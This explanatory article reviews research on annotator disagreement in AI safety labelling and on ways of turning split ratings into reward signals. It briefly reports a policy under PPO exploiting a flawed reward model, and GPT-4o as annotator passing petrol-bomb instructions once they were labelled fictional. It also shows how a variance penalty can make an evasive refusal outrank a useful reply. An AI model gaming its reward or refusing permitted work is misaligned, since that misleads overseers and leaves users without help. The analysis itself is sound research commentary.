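| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A normal greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
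| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected only cases with inconsistent ratings, which excluded anyone with a stable preference. The table therefore can't show how common non-attitudes are, and the single case in the last row doesn't mean that only 2% of annotations reflect genuine preferences.

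The sorting also involved a lot of interpretation. The researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. The type of content was one of their criteria, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category. Careless use of the rating scale could produce the same ratings, which would make them artifacts. The distinction hardly matters for training, because a rating of 10, 50 or 100 for the same greeting is useless in either case.

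### Whether similar prompts are equivalent

The second test is more directly relevant to safety. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings. Only seven pairs met the similarity threshold. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and decided that one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four.

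| Subject of the pair | Researcher's expectation | Average ratings, first and second prompt | Strongly inconsistent annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6.2, 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | Equal | 48.2, 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Interfering with a nuclear reactor | Equal | 79.6, 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Winning young people's trust online | First worse | 85.9, 79.5 | 3.0% |
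| Student records | Second worse | 28.4, 51.1 | 7.4% |
| Children tormenting a cat | Second worse | 68.2, 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Objects used for self-injury | Second worse | 63.1, 68.4 | 11.2% |

Paired ratings counted as "strongly inconsistent" if they differed by more than 30 points for equivalent prompts, or by more than 15 points in the unexpected direction for the others. Seventy-eight of 673 paired ratings (11.6%) met this definition.

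The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms is much higher, at 240 of 673 pairs, or 35.7%. It counts every gap of at least 15 points, including gaps between prompts that the researcher thought people should rate differently. About 106 of the 240 were gaps of this sort in the expected direction. So 44% of the supposed inconsistencies were people making the distinction that the researcher had made. (This uses the appendix's definition of a consistent answer. The main text gives another, which doesn't fit the published averages.)

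Even the three "equivalent" pairs are debatable. One reactor prompt asks how to override controls while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would probably see the same danger in both, but to a layperson the second may sound more like an attempt to run the plant efficiently. The average fell by 15 points from one prompt to the other. Random instability wouldn't produce that, so many annotators seem to have responded to the same difference in wording. They may have misjudged the danger because they lacked technical knowledge, but they still had a view.

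In the app pair, one prompt says the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Under the paper's own criteria, a stated intention to reduce harm should lower the rating, so this pair arguably belongs with the non-equivalent ones. The Goldman Sachs pair is the most convincing match, and only 5% of annotators rated its two prompts more than 30 points apart.

These objections don't explain every case. One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, and it is hard to see a considered view behind that. PluriHarms shows that wording affects harm ratings, but seven pairs are too few to show how often this happens, and the ratings don't distinguish people without opinions from people who noticed a real difference.

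### What the filter removes

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The filter didn't use the similar prompts. It used a different measure, which compares an annotator's ratings within one of 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, with that person's ratings in general:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

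Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. This interpretation is doubtful because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about privacy 100, 100, 95, 100 and 100, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. The variances are 4 and 976. If random sets of five prompts have a variance of 900 for both annotators, their ratios are 0.004 and 1.08. The second annotator appears to have answered at random, but may have ranked the prompts carefully and might give the same five ratings next month.

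This weakness matters because the ratio is related to how strictly annotators rate. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. Another explanation is that strict annotators rate nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100, so their ratings vary little. If so, the filter mostly removes people who are more permissive or who draw finer distinctions.

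The 18.6% is also uncertain. The researchers obtained it by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Seventeen prompts changed label when they drew only from the consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Assuming there were 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the published figure may include changes that come from filtering out the *consistent* annotators.

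Some labels would change under any filter. If 60% of all annotators would call Reply A unsafe, most of a random panel of five would still disagree 32% of the time. The simulation compared only the consistent half, the inconsistent half and all annotators. Adding random halves to the comparison would show how many of the 17 changes were due to selecting annotators by consistency. A changed label isn't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

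The filter probably doesn't single out a demographic group, since age, gender, race, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. It could still remove people with unusual views. Suppose an Orvani annotator rates sly jokes about her people as more harmful than open insults, because readers see through the insults. Her ratings would look like non-attitudes if they were checked against the order a researcher expected. One annotator in PluriHarms rated the self-injury prompt 45 when the user claimed to want to avoid the risks and 0 when the user gave no reason. The paper treats this as incoherent, but the annotator may have distrusted the user's claim.

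Repeating identical texts is a fairer test, because it depends only on whether people give the same answers again. The Orvani annotator would pass it. Discounting unstable answers also makes more sense than excluding people. In the paper's statistical model, differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variance in the ratio not explained by personal traits, while differences between themes account for about half.

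Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5–8% of their texts again, at least 20 texts after the first showing. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 texts each, and repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. An annotator who gives the same answer on 80 of the 100 repeats has a true consistency rate between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to rule out guessing. But 100 repeats spread over 36 themes average fewer than three per theme, too few to show which themes the annotator labels inconsistently.

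## Why annotators disagree about safety

Annotators who each give consistent answers over time can still disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements about safety to three causes. Annotators make mistakes when they misunderstand the task or do it carelessly. Rules can be ambiguous, with wording that allows more than one reasonable reading. Annotators can also have different values, so they disagree about what counts as harm even when they read a rule the same way.

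Training and quality control reduce disagreement caused by mistakes, and a clearer safety policy reduces disagreement caused by ambiguity. When annotators disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement the same way, because it gives a careless vote the same weight as a considered objection.

### Three explanations of the 6–4 vote

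Any of the three causes could have split the ten annotators over the summaries of the forum post.

| Cause | How it could produce the vote | Question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Developers asked which reply was safer, but four annotators picked the better summary | "What did we ask you to compare?" |
| Ambiguous rule | The policy forbids accusing a group of crimes but doesn't mention summaries, and four annotators think Reply A only passes on the poster's accusation | "Does this rule cover a summary of someone else's post?" |
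| Different values | All ten see that Reply A accuses the Orvani, but four care more about a summary without commentary than about the risk to the Orvani | "Should the policy forbid Reply A?" |

The causes can also occur together. Suppose one of the four dissenters misunderstood the task, two read the rule differently and one disagrees with the rule. Explaining the task again would change the vote to 7–3, and clarifying the rule would then change it to 9–1. The last dissenter understands both the task and the rule, so more annotator training won't change that vote.

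But clarifying a rule often settles a question of value. Developers could add the sentence "A summary must attribute accusations to whoever made them", and all ten annotators might then choose Reply B. If developers instead added "A summary may repeat its source's claims without comment", all ten might choose Reply A. Both sentences are clear, but choosing between them means deciding how much protection the Orvani should get when a user wants a plain summary. Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about the principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making it precise requires choosing whose understanding of those words to adopt.

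When annotators all agree after developers clarify a policy, their agreement shows only that they can follow the new wording. To find out whether annotators also disagreed about values, developers have to ask them what the policy should require, separately from what it does require.

### DICES

Texts usually get three to five annotators each, which is too few to show whether groups of people judge safety differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more annotators in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

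The dataset has two parts. In DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each judged some of 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. These raters all judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group having received worse conversations.

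Some of the material is not obviously dangerous. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models simulate people's answers, includes a DICES conversation in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot says it is glad. The chatbot's last reply is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The question is whether this is unsafe "for any reason". Raters might disagree about whether the chatbot is politely ending the chat or turning away someone who is hiding distress.

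In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". A rater with an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would therefore call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless work by checking how fast raters answered and whether they gave every conversation the same label. They excluded 19 raters, leaving 104. These checks don't catch a rater who slowly and carefully answers the wrong question, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

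Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts help to write the rating guidelines, so they may have recognised violations that the crowd missed, but the labels are also consistent with the experts being stricter than the public.

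### Differences between demographic groups

Which group of raters agrees most among themselves depends on the measure of agreement. In DICES-350, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on one standard measure. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence safety judgments more than others.

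*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses multilevel models to estimate the effects of race, gender and age on safety ratings across all 1,340 conversations, while allowing for differences between individual raters. The effects depended on combinations of traits, so an average for women or for one racial group can hide differences within that group. They also depended on the conversation, including how harmful it was. A developer therefore can't measure how strict a group is once and then apply the same correction to every text.

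A newer dataset, DIVE, applies a similar design to AI-generated images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each combining a gender, an age group and an ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 raters saw each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs and judged how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

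The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. If one picks a woman and a man at random, the probability that the woman gives the higher rating for harm to herself is 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.57 for a Black and a white rater, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of their rating. The gaps shrank when raters estimated harm to others, to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and white raters, so the measured disagreement between groups depends on which question raters are asked.

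Rastogi and colleagues also divided agreement within each group by agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but 1.39 for the youngest Black raters and 1.06 for the oldest. Like the analysis of DICES, this suggests that broad categories combine people with rather different views. DIVE's numbers don't apply directly to text, since a picture can disturb people in ways a description doesn't.

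### Annotator Policy Models

Demographic averages show who disagrees but not which features of a text people react to. Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer the reasons from the annotators' labels. Their Annotator Policy Model is a small, readable model that predicts one annotator's verdicts from the concepts in a text.

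To build a list of concepts, the researchers had GPT-4o go through BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and replies with safety labels, and list words and phrases relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for instance, became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. A model that compares meanings then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as a mention of a weapon, so that any judgment about harm comes from the annotator.

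They then fitted a model to each annotator's labels. One version is

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ_j w_j c_j), with every w_j ≥ 0

Here σ is the logistic function from the first section, c_j is 1 if concept *j* is present and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the concept's weight. The starting value *b* is normally negative, so a text counts as safe unless its concepts give enough evidence of harm. When GPT-4o was the annotator, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33, so the presence of that concept multiplied the odds of an "unsafe" label by about 3.8.

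The other version is a list of rules, and a text counts as unsafe if it meets any of them. For the forum post, two annotators might have these rules:

| Annotator | Unsafe if the reply contains | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | an accusation of crime AND a protected group | unsafe | unsafe |
| Second | an accusation of crime AND a protected group AND the model endorsing the claim | unsafe | safe |

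Comparing the lists shows that the annotators disagree about whether endorsement matters. This helps someone rewriting the policy more than knowing only that they disagree about Reply B.

### How well the models predict annotators

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method mainly on AI annotators. The weighted version correctly predicted 73–82% of labels on BeaverTails texts kept out of training, depending on the annotator, and 74–79% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. It predicted 90% of the human labels that came with BeaverTails and 76% of those from WildGuardMix. The paper's summary gives accuracy on AI annotators as above 80%, which is true for three of the five on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix.

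When most texts are safe, a classifier can also miss many unsafe ones and still score high accuracy. On WildGuardMix, the rule version caught only 48–62% of the texts that an AI annotator had labeled unsafe. A developer reading its rules would therefore get an incomplete account of what that annotator labels unsafe.

A second check used artificial annotators with known differences. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The models fitted to these two annotators recovered the difference, with drug concepts appearing in the first model and weapon concepts in the second.

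The third check used counterfactual edits. The researchers took a text that an annotator had called unsafe, found the concepts behind the model's prediction and had GPT-4o make a small edit to change them. If those concepts were the annotator's real reason, the annotator should now call the text safe. The annotator and the model gave matching labels for most of the edited texts, but some edits were poor. In one case GPT-4o left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note calling them fictional, and GPT-4o as annotator then changed its label from "unsafe" to "safe". That change is a worrying sign about the annotator, but it can't be used to judge whether the model had found the right concept.

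### What the models found in DICES

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues wrote a separate list of 54 concepts that also covered behaviour, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each human annotator and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Three patterns stood out:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely.
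- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a mistake, since the task was to judge the last reply, and the other two as ambiguity in the policy. The first pattern may also come from ambiguous instructions. Raters had to assess the highlighted last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contained harm or bias, and raters may have seen similar wording. Oesterling and colleagues also report using all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom the creators of DICES had excluded for poor work, so carelessness may account for some of the unusual rules.

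Researchers looked for differences in values between demographic groups by fitting rules to the majority vote within each group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the suggestion unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

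To check that such rules reflected real differences, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured the share that only the first group's distinctive rules could explain. For example, 12 out of 20 such conversations would give a score of 0.6. Most groups also had rules for conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training on the majority's labels would teach a model that those conversations are acceptable.

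This evidence is suggestive at best. The paper does not report accuracy on unseen conversations for the human annotators, and 350 conversations are few for choosing among combinations of 54 concepts. Some distinctive rules may just describe a group's votes on one or two conversations. Splitting the raters into random groups and repeating the analysis would show how many distinctive rules arise by chance.

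Even an accurate rule doesn't reveal the cause of a disagreement. An annotator whose rule is that changing the subject is unsafe may have misunderstood the task or read a vague policy strictly, or she may believe that a chatbot should always correct falsehoods. Oesterling and colleagues admit that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. The models also can't represent a feature that makes a text safer, because no weight is negative. If "offers no evidence" in Reply B reassures an annotator, the models can only represent this as the absence of some unsafe concept, such as endorsement. The models are best used to choose which questions to ask annotators.

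### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) worked with three certified psychiatrists to test whether using experts instead of crowdworkers would eliminate disagreement. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described symptoms at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. One user with a drinking problem said only that his after-work routine had become "more... elaborate", while another said outright that he was drinking far more. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 replies.

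The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, practising on sample replies and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for single ratings and each psychiatrist's mean score.

| Factor | ICC | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
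| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the range to 0.223–0.556, which is still fair at best.

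Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but by their own figures it was about as high on hallucinations and delusions. They measured disagreement by how far the three ratings lay from their average. The figure was 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. For comparison, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67, and ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, so the average difference between topics is modest. The difference is clearer among the ten most disputed replies, seven of which, including the top six, concerned suicide or self-harm.

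### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Psychiatrist A first checked whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive people away. C stressed that a reply that suits one culture might fail in another, and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly.

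These outlooks best explain the ratings for boundaries. Annotator C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and told the interviewer that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Annotator A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

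Jafari and colleagues present this as a conflict of values that better instructions can't resolve. But the scoring guide was also ambiguous. A score of 2 meant that a reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where warranted. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. One more sentence in the guide might have removed much of the disagreement. That sentence would also have decided whether A or C was right about what a chatbot owes its users, so the guide's ambiguity is hard to separate from the conflict of values.

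In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet they interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. If C used the guide correctly, C saw the least danger of the three psychiatrists and faulted the replies mainly for lacking empathy and disclaimers. If C read the scale backwards, some of the measured disagreement comes from that mistake, though the rating screen described every score, which makes this less likely.

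The study also can't show how common each outlook is. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so researchers can't separate the effects of an outlook from one person's habits. The researchers also chose people with different specialties and orientations, which probably increased disagreement. All three trained in the United States. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study didn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. The interviews came after the ratings, when the psychiatrists may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time. Jafari and colleagues suggest having experts state their outlook before they start, so that researchers can predict the ratings and test those predictions.

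Another limit is that the psychiatrists judged single replies to invented users, without the history, body language or follow-up questions they would have in a clinic. As B pointed out, each had to imagine the person reading the reply, and they may have imagined different people. Some of their disagreement might disappear with a fuller case. Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof. Expertise and a shared scoring guide did not produce agreement in this setting, but other panels might do better.

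In October 2025, OpenAI also reported on agreement between clinicians about ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. These results can be compared with the psychiatrists' only if the clinicians answered similar questions and the researchers calculated agreement in the same way. Pairs of psychiatrists gave identical scores on the five-point scale 32–38% of the time. They would have agreed more often if they had only judged each reply acceptable or unacceptable, because a 4 and a 5 would then usually count as the same verdict.

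High percentage agreement at OpenAI would not contradict the low ICCs, because clinicians who accept most replies will often agree by chance. A useful comparison would have both panels rate the same replies on the same scale, and would report results for replies about suicide and self-harm separately.

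## Turning disagreement into a reward

Policy optimisation needs a single number for each reply, so developers have to combine the judgments of annotators who disagree, usually without knowing why. Any rule for combining them therefore relies on a guess about the cause, and a rule that removes mistakes in one case can discard a justified objection in another.

### Eight rules and what they assume

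In the table, n annotators judge the same case. For a preference pair, q is the share of annotators who prefer Reply B. For ratings of a single reply, x_i is annotator i's rating, m is the average rating, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings spread around m.

| Rule | Training signal | Assumed cause of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | B wins if q > 0.5 | Mistakes by the minority |
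| Unanimous cases only | Use the case only if q is 0 or 1 | Mistakes or an ambiguous policy, which make the case unusable |
| Averaging | m = (1/n) Σ x_i | Mistakes that cancel out, or values that developers may trade off |
| Keeping every rating | One training example per annotator | Any cause, since every judgment counts as evidence |
| Soft label | q itself, such as 0.6 | Any cause, as above |
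| Mean reduced by spread | m − k × s, where developers choose k | Mistakes or ambiguity that make the average unreliable |
| Predicted distribution | A mean and a standard deviation for each reply | Lasting differences between people, such as values |
| Worst-off group | The lowest of the groups' average ratings | Different values in different groups |

Majority vote works well when dissenting annotators are mistaken. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But this calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that mistakes are independent. The four people who preferred Reply A shared a reason, so a hundred annotators might well split 60–40, and the larger vote would be no better for judging whether the 40 had a valid reason.

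Using only unanimous cases discards much of the data. Three annotators who are each independently right 80% of the time all agree on 52% of cases, and ten all agree on only 11%. The remaining cases are mostly easy. They include almost nothing like the forum post, yet a reward model trained on them must still score replies to such posts during policy optimisation.

### The 6–4 vote as a gap in reward

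Let Δ be the reward of Reply B minus the reward of Reply A. Under majority vote, B is simply the winner and the loss is −ln σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows. Nothing in this one case tells the reward model to stop widening the gap. With a soft label, the loss is

loss = −0.6 × ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 × ln σ(−Δ)

This is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, so the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405.

Keeping every vote as a separate example leads to the same gap. The ten votes become six examples in which B wins and four in which A wins, and their total loss is ten times the soft-label loss. The only difference is that a case with ten annotators counts ten times as much as a case with one.

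Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. The formula in the first section shows that policy optimisation multiplies the odds of B by e^(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the model writes B 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.5 it writes B 69% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 98%. So even when the reward model accurately represents a split vote, optimisation with a small β can produce a model that almost always writes B.

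Losing one of the two replies matters when both are acceptable. But if Reply A breaks the safety policy, the model shouldn't write it 40% of the time just because four in ten people liked it.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Soft labels produced smaller gaps in reward, as the calculation predicts. Neither kind of label was consistently more accurate. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels when trained on one dataset, but 79.4% and 77.7% when trained on another. The difference was clearer during PPO, when the model trained against the majority-label reward soon began to exploit that reward's flaws and wrote worse replies.

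### Equal averages, different spreads

Suppose four annotators rate how safe two replies are, from 1 to 5. One reply gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and the other gets 1, 1, 5, 5. Averaging the ratings gives both replies the same reward, 3, even though two annotators gave the second reply the lowest safety rating.

Subtracting half the standard deviation gives the uncontested reply a higher reward than the contested one. The standard deviations are 0 and 2 (dividing by the number of ratings), so the rewards become 3 and 2. If the model started out equally likely to write either reply, with β = 1, it would then write the uncontested one 73% of the time instead of 50%.

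This kind of caution can reward evasive replies. Suppose six annotators give Reply B a 5 and four give it a 1 because they dislike the remark about evidence. Its average is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 1.96, so its reduced reward is 2.42. A third reply, which politely declines to summarise the post, gets a 3 from everyone, so its reward stays at 3. The refusal now ranks above the summary, even though its average score is lower. A developer who used the penalty everywhere could train a model to avoid any subject people feel strongly about.

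### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A soft label can't tell these situations apart in the first place. Two replies that everyone finds about equally good and two that people feel strongly about in opposite directions can both produce a 6–4 vote, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small gap. A richer reward model predicts two numbers for each reply, a mean r and a standard deviation s. The version that Fang and colleagues study assumes normally distributed rewards, which gives

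P(B beats A) = Φ((r(B) − r(A)) / √(s(B)² + s(A)²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability, much as σ does.

Preference pairs alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. Φ gives 0.6 when the fraction in the brackets is 0.253. The difference in means must then be 0.36 if both standard deviations are 1, or 3.58 if both are 10. Both versions predict a 6–4 vote exactly, so training on preference pairs can't distinguish between them. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number never changes a prediction.

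Their remedy is to ask about single replies as well as pairs. Let q₁ be the probability that a reply is at least acceptable and q₂ the probability that it is good, with thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ on the reward scale. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the numbers that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, a reply that 84% of people would call acceptable and 50% would call good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% would call it acceptable and the share calling it good stays the same, the mean doesn't change but the standard deviation rises to 2.

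Fang and colleagues didn't have such answers from people. They instead took one quality score per reply from another reward model or an AI annotator and divided the scores into three bands. A single score doesn't directly measure how much people would disagree, so the learned spread probably mixes human disagreement with how hard the score is for their reward model to predict.

The method still improved accuracy on RewardBench. With one training dataset, soft labels scored 71.7% and the new versions scored between 78% and 82%. Results on a second test with the same training data were mixed. Two of the three new versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% for soft labels.

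They also tried cautious rewards, scoring each reply by a low quantile instead of the mean. A low quantile is a value that the reply's reward would exceed most of the time. (The 31% quantile is the mean minus half the standard deviation, the same reduction as in the example above.) When they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, using lower quantiles led to better replies. They measured quality with a larger reward model, so this supports caution about unreliable rewards but doesn't establish that people would have preferred the results.

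### Why pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

When developers pool comparisons from people with different views, they usually train the reward model without data on who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) shows that ordinary preference learning then ranks replies by Borda count, a method from voting theory that adds up how often each option beats each of the others.

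The reason is visible in the Bradley-Terry loss. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each reply its own score, the loss is smallest when, for every reply *a*,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b), summed over the other replies b

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the number *a* actually received. A reply with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their recorded wins.

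The result can be surprising, as when the forum example includes a Reply C that is only the headline "Orvani thefts on Mill Street". Six annotators rank the replies B, A, C from best to worst. The other four, who dislike commentary most, rank them A, C, B.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 6 | – | 6 | 12 |
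| C | 0 | 4 | – | 4 |

Reply A gets the highest score, although six of the ten annotators prefer B to A and consider A unsafe. The fitted scores are 1.55 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer A to B 58% of the time, when only 40% of them did. With β = 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to write A or B would write A about 95% of the time. If the developers had left C out of the data and kept the same judgments of A and B, B would have led by 0.405 and the language model would have written B about 98% of the time.

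A Borda count is reasonable for many purposes, because a widely tolerated reply is often better than a divisive one, and here four people rank B last while nobody ranks A last. In safety work, however, a ranking doesn't record that six people think A should not be written at all. A reward model with larger capacity won't fix this, because the information about who was judging and why is missing.

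### Protecting the worst-off group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a reward model for each group and reward the language model according to the group that fares worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to language models. Suppose Orvani residents make up a tenth of the annotators and the groups give these average ratings:

| | Orvani residents | Everyone else | Overall average | Worst-off group |
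|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Reply B | 4 | 3 | 3.1 | 3 |

Averaging ranks A higher because nine-tenths of the annotators slightly prefer it. The worst-off rule ranks B higher because the Orvani lose far more from A than the others lose from B.

The rule's weak point is that it depends on comparing scores between groups. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to all of one group's scores changes none of its preferences, but the group will then never count as the worst off. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem only if the groups use the scale in the same way. A group whose members give everything a 1 or 2 would control the reward on every subject.

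Someone also has to define the groups, and people within each group still disagree. In the experiment described below, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings ranged from only 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups examined.

Yan and colleagues use a milder version of the rule, although their worst case is the least favourable of several reward models rather than a group of people. Their objective is

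λ × (result under the main reward model) + (1 − λ) × (result under the least favourable one)

Each result includes the usual KL penalty. They reject the pure worst case because it tends to produce mediocre replies everywhere and depends heavily on which reward models are in the set. The same formula, applied to the groups in the table with the overall average in the main role and λ = 0.4, would score A at 2.08 and B at 3.04. B would score higher until λ exceeds 0.77.

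Their work also shows that agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee reliable rewards. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible replies, the reward model learned wrong scores even though the annotator never made a mistake, mainly because the comparisons covered too few of the combinations.

### Five rules tested on the same ratings

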